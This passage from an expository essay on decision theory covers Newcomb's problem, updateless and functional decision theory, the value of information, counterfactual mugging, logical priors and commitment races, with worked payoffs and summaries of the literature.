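Before the prediction, both causal and evidential reasoners should pay up to $799,100 to be bound to the first procedure. The proof that the best acts make up the best procedure doesn't apply here, because it assumes that an agent's procedure can't affect what the agent will observe.

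An updateless agent chooses the procedure that looks best from its prior, the probabilities it had before it observed anything, and keeps to that procedure whatever it then observes. It leaves the $1,000 even when it can see the million. Barnett defends a causal version, in which the agent evaluates its whole policy and ignores some of what it has observed, and argues that this becomes a virtue when an agent needs to give reliable assurances.

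Schwarz thinks the rational choice is to take both boxes, because the agent can see the money and taking both guarantees $1,000 more. He also questions the claim that updateless and functional agents do better. Among agents who see the same thing, whether a full box or an empty one, those who take both end up richer. Updateless and functional agents do better only if the comparison includes how often each kind of agent sees a full box.

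### A driver who can't tell the exits apart

The best act can also differ from the best procedure when there is no predictor. In the absent-minded driver puzzle, someone is driving along a motorway with two exits that look the same. Leaving at the first is worth nothing to her, leaving at the second is worth £400, and missing both is worth £100. When she reaches an exit, she can't remember whether she has already passed one.

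Since the exits look the same, she has to treat them alike. If she plans always to leave, she takes the first exit and gets nothing, so the better plan is to keep driving, which gets her £100.

But suppose she follows this plan, reaches an exit and thinks again. She passes both exits on every trip, so this one is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth half of £400, or £200, while driving on is worth £100. If she acts on this reasoning, though, she will leave at the first exit and get nothing. Before setting out, she should therefore pay up to £100 to stop herself from reconsidering. As with the two identical programs, the same reasoning occurs at both exits, and her mistake is to assume that she can change its result at one without changing it at the other.

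The conflict is less stubborn than in Newcomb's problem. Suppose she can roll a die at each exit and drive on with probability x. Her average is then

400x(1 − x) + 100x² = 400x − 300x²

This is highest when x is 2/3, which gives about £133. Randomising helps because it is the only way she can sometimes treat the two exits differently. On this plan she always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two-thirds of her trips, so 60% of the exits she meets are first exits. If she reconsiders at an exit using those odds, and assumes she will roll the die at the other exit, leaving and driving on are both worth £160, so she has no reason to abandon the plan.

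That result depends on the odds she uses. If she thinks each exit equally likely, leaving is worth £200 and driving on £150, and the conflict returns. The driver's case therefore shows that evaluating one act at a time can go wrong even without a predictor, but a causal theorist who chooses the odds carefully can avoid much of the trouble. A sign identifying each exit would help her far more. It would be worth about £267 to her, because she would reach home every time.

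### Whether acts and procedures answer different questions

On the view that judging acts and judging procedures are separate questions, taking both boxes is the best act, even though being someone who takes one is the best procedure. MacAskill distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a method for choosing them. Checkmate decides who wins at chess, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play worse than one who follows rules such as not bringing the queen out early. He argues that functional decision theory might similarly be a good method to have without giving the right verdict on each act.

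*functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* draws the line more sharply, saying that decision theory is about which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are desirable. A reader objected that this wins the argument by definition. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes an older version of the dispute, in which David Gauthier held that it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. Derek Parfit disagreed. If a demon tortures everyone above a certain level of rationality, it is better to be below that level, but that doesn't make the resulting acts rational.

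In MacAskill's Bomb case, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would have put no bomb there. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.

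Functional decision theory recommends Left. Judged in advance, taking Left is the better procedure unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶, because an agent who would take Left almost always finds it empty and saves $100. But this agent can see the bomb, and MacAskill holds that people who know exactly what each act will cause should choose the one with the best result, and that a theory that violates this principle can't be right.

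Defenders of updateless choice reply that the example shows only the one case in a trillion trillion where the procedure fails. They can also repeat the objection from the design stance that separate answers make an agent's decisions conflict. For example, someone who accepts both answers in Newcomb's problem will spend up to $799,000 on Thursday to prevent an act they will call rational on Monday.

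The two recommendations concern different acts with different effects, so the result is uncomfortable but not contradictory. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. Updateless choice also has a difficulty of its own, since the agent needs a prior as well as its present beliefs. It has to decide what it should have believed before it observed anything, including which mathematical truths it should already have known, and different answers can lead to different choices.

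Schwarz agrees that an engineer should care about how an agent performs over its lifetime, but suggests changing what the agent wants instead of how it decides. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, a woman and her clone each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. If the woman is a selfish causal reasoner, she confesses. If she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she compares their total years in prison. When the clone stays silent, the total is two years if the woman also stays silent and ten if she confesses. When the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. She can therefore stay silent without a new decision theory. Schwarz says she would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours.

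### Recasting the dispute as a theory of commitment

A 2026 proposal keeps the recommendations of functional and updateless theories but stops calling them decision theory. It starts from the point, accepted by all sides, that people sometimes gain by binding themselves in advance. For example, a near-perfect predictor finds someone dying in the desert and will drive him to town only if it expects him to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying, although in the desert he would gladly have bound himself to pay.

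The proposal is to make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would still study which acts are rational, while commitment theory would study which acts people should bind themselves to, even if those acts will be irrational when the time comes to do them. A causal theorist could accept all this and still call it irrational to leave the $1,000 in box A.

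A general commitment also covers problems the agent hasn't foreseen, which the offer on Thursday can't do. A causal reasoner who made such a commitment years ago and first heard about Newcomb's problem on Monday would therefore do as well as Gloria.

The date of the commitment still matters. If the psychologist made his prediction last year from the woman's school records, a commitment she makes today can't cause the deposit. A causal reasoner therefore has no reason to include him in the commitment, but an updateless agent would refuse his $1,000 anyway. The proposal's answer is that hardly anyone has been the subject of such a detailed prediction. This is plausible for people, but it means the two approaches agree only in practice.

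It is also unclear whether people can bind themselves just by resolving to. The proposal compares the commitment to deciding in the evening to get up early, which sometimes works. One reader who liked the idea expected that he would give up a few hundred dollars to keep an earlier commitment, but would not burn to death for it. A good predictor would know this about him, so the commitment would help him in Newcomb's problem but not in Bomb.

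## When an answer makes the expected result worse

An evidential reasoner does much worse in Newcomb's problem if it can see into box B, because it then takes both boxes. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and will take into account whether box B is covered, the reasoner should pay up to $799,000 to cover it.

Good's theorem, that free information never lowers expected utility, doesn't apply here because the reasoner's probabilities for what is in B depend on the act it is considering. Its other assumptions can fail too, and an agent that expects one of them to fail may be right to turn down a free answer.

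In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow give advice that needs fewer assumptions. They say an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The haulier could tell her driver to take the coast road if the barrier is down and the pass if it is up, without hearing about the barrier herself. She could also name the same road for both cases, so her best instruction can't be worse than the best single road.

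This helps to identify why an answer does harm. If an agent would lose by hearing the answer, but not by instructing someone else to act on it, the cause is how the agent would choose afterwards. If it would lose either way, the cause is the information itself.

### When other people respond to what the agent knows

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that public information can destroy insurance. Suppose two growers each have a crop worth £100, and hail will ruin exactly one of them, each equally likely to be hit. Each grower's utility is the square root of their money. If they agree to share the surviving crop equally, each ends up with £50, a utility of about 7.07.

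If a forecaster first announces where the hail will fall, the grower with the safe crop won't share. Each grower then has an even chance of £100 or nothing, which gives an average utility of 5. A guaranteed £25 has the same utility, so each should pay up to £25 to delay the announcement until they have signed an agreement to share. Good's theorem assumes that the same acts remain available after the observation, and here the announcement removes the option of sharing.

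A secret forecast would help the grower who hears it. She would share only if the hail was going to hit her own crop, and would average about 8.54. But if her neighbour knows that she has heard the forecast, he will take her willingness to share as a sign that his crop is safe, and refuse, so she may need to prove that she hasn't heard it. Asking a solicitor to hear the forecast and act on it wouldn't help, because the neighbour would distrust the solicitor's offer in the same way. Nor would better reasoning help her, because the harm comes from the information itself.

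### When the agent can't rely on its own response

Skyrms describes a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who learns correctly but then picks the worst act. In the earlier example, A pays £100 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, while B always pays £60. Learning the state is normally worth £20. But either of these people would then take B in state 1 and A in state 2, averaging £30 instead of the £60 they would get by taking B without learning the state. They should refuse the answer, or let someone else act on it.

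Ahmed and Salow's own example is an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If it points to 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

An agent can now buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Without looking, the agent values each bet at 50 cents and buys neither. If it glances while the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even, so it buys the bet on even and loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so an agent that takes a free look always loses 60 cents.

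It seems that if the agent has narrowed the hand's position to 52, 53 and 54, it could infer that the hand is at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that the agent can't tell exactly which three positions its evidence leaves open, but some philosophers deny that evidence can be hidden from the person who has it. Another objection is that a glance should make the middle position the most likely. The example works only if the agent gives 52 and 54 a probability of more than 25% each. If it gave 53 a probability of 80%, it would buy the winning bet.

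It is doubtful that anyone's eyesight works like this, but the case shows how much the theorem assumes about observation. The case also violates Skyrms's weaker condition, that an agent should trust its future probabilities. If this agent supposes that it will be two-thirds confident of "even", it should conclude that the position is odd. A machine that read the clock exactly and bought the matching bet would earn the agent 40 cents every time, so the problem is how the agent uses its blurred evidence.

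### When the agent doesn't maximise expected utility

A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. An agent makes two separate choices, one between the first two gambles below and one between the last two. The prizes are in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | Number is 1 | Number is 2 to 11 | Number is 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Slightly likelier prize | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Risky million | 0 | 5 | 1 |
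| Certain million | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer the long shot in the first choice and the certain million in the second. No assignment of utilities can justify both preferences, because the two choices differ only when the number is above 11, and in that case both gambles within each choice pay the same. The economist Maurice Allais used such examples to argue against expected utility theory.

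Now suppose the agent learns, before choosing, whether the number is above 11. If it is, the two gambles in each pair are equally good. If it isn't, both pairs offer the same choice, between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Whichever option the agent then prefers, it goes against its original preference in one of the pairs. In that pair, it has reason to refuse the information. Peter Wakker argued in 1988 that this holds generally for agents who violate the relevant axiom of expected utility theory.

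The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory that lets agents give bad outcomes extra weight. In one version, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each further gain in utility, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Before looking, the agent values the certain million at 1 and the risky option at 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1, or about 0.990. But if it learns that the number is 11 or less, it values the risky option at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and will take it. Looking first therefore replaces a choice the agent valued at 1 with one it valued at 0.990.

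Critics reply that a bookmaker could charge this agent $1 to choose without looking, even though the certain million was on offer for free. Defenders answer that the certain million wasn't really available to an agent that knew it would change its mind. Ahmed and Salow add that evidence can mislead, so someone who cares especially about bad outcomes may reasonably worry about learning a little. They don't claim to settle whether such preferences are rational. The agent loses nothing by looking if it can first leave an instruction to take the certain million whatever the number. The harm comes from its later choice, which people who accept expected utility theory will attribute to its preferences.

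### Avoiding information and avoiding bad news

An evidential reasoner that covers box B also protects itself from a choice it would make later. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a version in which the experimenters will reveal what is in B unless the agent pays $1. The reasoner pays because it would take both boxes after seeing the contents, whatever they were, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this. If it could instruct someone to take only B regardless, it wouldn't need to pay.

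They consider another of their cases more damaging. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later flash is red too. The kidnappers wipe his memory between rounds, and he is certain he will make the same choice each time he sees red.

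John now sees red. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident of torture. If he is someone who pays, this flash may be rigged, so it is weaker evidence of torture. His probability of torture is then about 87%, if he gives equal weight to each red flash he might be seeing. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends paying if John cares enough about the difference. But paying can't affect the coin, and no later decision depends on what he learns.

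The calculation relies on a disputed view about memory loss. On a rival view, John learns from seeing red only that he sees red at least once, and his probability of torture is about 84% whether or not he pays. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that their argument fails on that view. If their view is right, evidential decision theory is at fault, since the light doesn't harm John.

An agent who follows causal decision theory makes neither payment. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory when observations only inform the agent about the state. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* nevertheless says that causal decision theory sometimes gives information a negative value. That can happen if the agent's ignorance would influence a prediction that someone has yet to make, but then the observation also affects the prediction. Agents who follow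 the logical decision theories that the introduction favours, which include functional decision theory, would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing the million, so they can look safely.

### Paying to avoid a choice

Causal reasoners have their own weakness, which *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates with an adversarial offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so a buyer finds the $3 25% of the time and loses 25 cents on average.

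A causal reasoner treats the boxes' contents as fixed. Since the seller expected him to buy at most one box, at least one contains money. His probabilities that each box contains money must therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least half. That box seems worth at least $1.50, so he buys it.

Suppose he knows on Monday that he will face this offer on Tuesday, and he can pay 20 cents to cancel it. He knows that he would buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

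The buyer is paying to avoid making a choice, not to avoid learning an answer. If he could see which box was full, he would gain $2. But the seller can't let him look and still predict accurately, because he would never take the box she expected him to buy.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can explain paying to be bound early by pointing out that early binding influences the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that this explanation isn't available here, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday, before both decisions. They consider several other replies:

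- The buyer could try to be unpredictable. But a seller who is right only 55% of the time can still profit by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3.
- He could toss a coin to choose a box. The seller could respond by emptying both boxes if she sees him do it.
- He could follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. That saves the 20 cents, but it doesn't help if Tuesday's offer is the only one.
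- He could use a range of probabilities and judge each box by the worst case. He would then buy neither box, and could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The last reply seems the most promising for a causal theorist, though it means giving up ordinary expected utility.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails.

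Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950

Once the agent knows that the coin has landed tails, paying only loses it $100. Causal and evidential reasoners will therefore refuse, and the predictor, knowing this, will give them nothing after heads. They would all agree to the deal if they could do so before seeing the coin. Seeing the coin before they decide, even for free, therefore costs them $4,950 on average.

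An updateless agent pays the $100 because paying looked best from its prior. Critics say this throws money away for the sake of something that didn't happen. Defenders reply that only agents who would pay ever receive the $10,000. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether an agent should still give weight to heads when it knows the coin landed tails.

### The same deal with a digit of π

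Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* replaces the coin with the millionth digit of π, drawing on an earlier problem by Wei Dai. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. The agent doesn't know the digit when it chooses how it will respond, but will be able to calculate it by the time the predictor asks.

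An ideal reasoner has no such conflict, because it has always known the digit. For a limited agent, Slepnev argues as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has to write a program that will face the predictor in its place, with the winnings going to the agent.
2. The program will have enough computing power to find the digit, though the agent doesn't.
3. All the agent has to settle is whether the program pays when asked.
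4. Making it pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
5. An agent that considers odd and even equally likely should accept that bet, so it should write a program that pays.

That program will still hand over $100 when it has a proof that the digit is even. A program that relied on the proof would refuse, because it would consider the odd case as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5. So calculating the digit leads the agent to refuse a deal it would have endorsed beforehand.

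In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, Slepnev responds that an agent should decline to calculate some things. The post describes ideas that he and Paul Christiano developed at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. The agent should still calculate when it faces an ordinary bet, such as one that pays $100 for correctly saying whether the digit is odd or even. The table shows what each approach is worth to an agent that doesn't yet know the digit.

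| Offer | Decide without calculating | Decide on the calculated digit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bet | $50 | $100 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | $0 |

To get both cases right, the proposed agent chooses which program to run next instead of choosing an act directly. It works roughly like this:

1. The agent starts with a set of mathematical theories and a weight for each. One might be ordinary arithmetic plus "the digit is even", and another ordinary arithmetic plus "the digit is odd". One of these must be inconsistent, but the agent doesn't yet know which.
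2. For each program it could run, it samples valid proofs from these theories and keeps those that derive a utility from running that program.
3. It averages the utilities and runs the program with the highest average.

The best program for the ordinary bet calculates the digit and bets accordingly, while the best one for the mugging pays. The agent judges programs by the prior it started with, so a later proof doesn't change its choice of program.

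One objection from readers of Slepnev's first post was that the problem may not be well defined. If the digit is odd, an agent that checks it will find that it is odd, so there may be no fact about what the agent would do after verifying that the digit was even. Another reader suggested that the predictor could use whichever claim had the shorter proof, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" or "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". But then an agent could lose the $10,000 just because the digit was easy to calculate.

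A more practical objection is that a digit of π, unlike a coin toss, may not be fair. A predictor that already knows the digits can pick an even one whenever it wants $100. The agent should therefore ask how the predictor chose the digit. With these stakes, paying is worthwhile if the chance of an odd digit is more than 1 in 101, so refusing is better only if the agent strongly suspects that the predictor deliberately picked an even one.

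### Which facts a prior should already contain

Step 1 of the proposal takes the weights on the theories as given. An earlier attempt to construct them added mathematical statements one at a time, checking only that no short proof exposed a contradiction. It failed because the process could reach a point where neither a statement nor its negation passed the check.

Even with a way to construct the weights, a designer has to decide how much mathematics the prior should include. Suppose one designer has looked up the millionth digit of π before writing an agent and another hasn't. If the digit is even, the first designer's agent will refuse the predictor and the second designer's will pay, although neither designer believed anything false. An agent whose prior includes no arithmetic would accept deals that benefit it only if 2 + 2 = 5. That seems absurd, but an agent whose prior includes every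 provable fact would gain nothing from having a prior of this kind.

These proposals give no principle for deciding which facts belong in the prior. A natural choice is to include whatever the designer knew when the agent began, but then the agent's choices depend on an arbitrary date. One reader of Slepnev's post worried that two agents with different dates might fail to cooperate when they otherwise could have. Slepnev thought such priors were probably right for deciding what kind of agent to write, but found it much harder to say which theory an agent should follow for itself.

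### Deciding too early

Committing to decisions before learning protects an agent from harmful answers, but the agent then decides with less knowledge. This problem is worse when other agents also commit early. Daniel Kokotajlo calls the resulting competition to commit first a commitment race.

Suppose two firms are dividing a market, and each can insist on the larger share or give way. If only one insists, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both give way, each gets 2, and if both insist, each gets nothing. A firm that learns its rival has irrevocably committed to insisting should give way and take 1. Knowing this, the rival has a reason to commit. The first firm would be safer if it were known to ignore such commitments, so it too has a reason to commit before learning what the rival has done, but if both commit to insisting, each gets nothing.

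Whether a firm should hurry depends on what kinds of rivals it faces. Suppose some rivals always insist, while the others give way to a firm that has committed and share equally with one that hasn't.

| Share of rigid rivals | Commit to insisting at once | Wait and respond |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.4 |

A firm that commits at once needs a good estimate of this share before it has had a chance to learn it. If it could find out each rival's type in secret, it would do better than in either column, averaging 2.2 when 40% of rivals are rigid. But once rivals notice that it responds to rigidity, more of them have a reason to become rigid.

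Martín Soto describes the general difficulty as a trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of committing beforehand. Updateless choice doesn't remove the trade-off, because the agent still has to settle on a prior at some point, and a poor prior can lock the agent into a disaster that a little more thought would have prevented.

Commitments can be less rigid than "always insist". Arbital describes Yudkowsky's suggestion for dividing $10. An agent that considers $5 fair always accepts $5 or more, and accepts lower offers just rarely enough that the proposer gets slightly less on average than by offering $5. For example, if the agent accepts $4 about 83% of the time, the proposer averages about $4.98 and so has no reason to offer less than $5. Two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness still usually reach a deal. This reduces the damage when commitments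 clash, but each agent has to decide in advance what it considers fair, and the suggestion doesn't determine what that should be.

### An oracle that foretells the agent's own act

An oracle could also tell an agent what the agent is going to do. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow imagines someone who can take either $1 or $100. A reliable oracle, whose forecasts are caused by the future events they describe, announces that this person will take the $1. Should the forecast affect the person's choice?

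Gallow thinks they should still take the $100, since the forecast changes neither what they want nor what each choice would bring. If they do take it, the forecast was false, or they misremembered it. If they take the $1, they may have known they would, but it wasn't inevitable. Similarly, someone who knows from experience that they will sleep through a meeting can't use that knowledge to justify staying in bed.

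An accurate forecast of an act therefore isn't advice to perform it. Which forecasts can come true depends on how the agent responds to them:

| The agent's response | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|
| Takes $100 whatever it hears | "You will take $100" |
| Does whatever the oracle foretells | Either |
| Does the opposite | Neither |

An agent that follows the forecast can lose $99 to an oracle that never makes a mistake. Unlike the oracle that named the haulier's best road, this one reliably predicts only which act will occur, not which act is best.

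Foreknowledge of events that the agent can't influence is ordinary information. In another of Gallow's examples, a bet on a fair coin wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails, so it is worth $25 on average. If an oracle foretells the toss, the agent can take the bet only when the coin will land heads, which raises the average to $50.

The difficult cases are those where the agent's act helps cause the event. For example, a pauper is about to go into battle. He has a 90% chance of surviving if he spends his savings on armour and a 10% chance if he doesn't. If he values his life at 10 and his savings at 1, the expected value is 9 if he buys armour and 2 if he doesn't. Then the oracle tells him he will survive.

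If he buys the armour, it will probably be the reason he survives, so the forecast doesn't show that he can save his money. On causal decision theory, if C is his probability that he will buy it, buying is now worth 9 + C and going without is worth 11 − 9C. Buying is therefore better only if C is above 20%. The forecast supports whichever choice he already expects to make, so it gives him no independent guidance.

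Gallow thinks this dependence on the agent's expectations is a real problem for causal decision theory, but that foreknowledge doesn't create it. The problem also arises when a traveller must choose between two cities and knows that Death is waiting in the one he was predicted to visit. Once he expects to go to one city, the other looks better.

The pauper can get firmer guidance by considering how he would respond to the forecast before he hears it. If he would go without armour on being told that he will survive, the oracle can truthfully tell him so only if he would survive unprotected, which has a 10% chance. If he would buy armour whatever he heard, he has a 90% chance of being told that he will survive. He should therefore plan to buy armour whatever the forecast, and should pay nothing to hear it.
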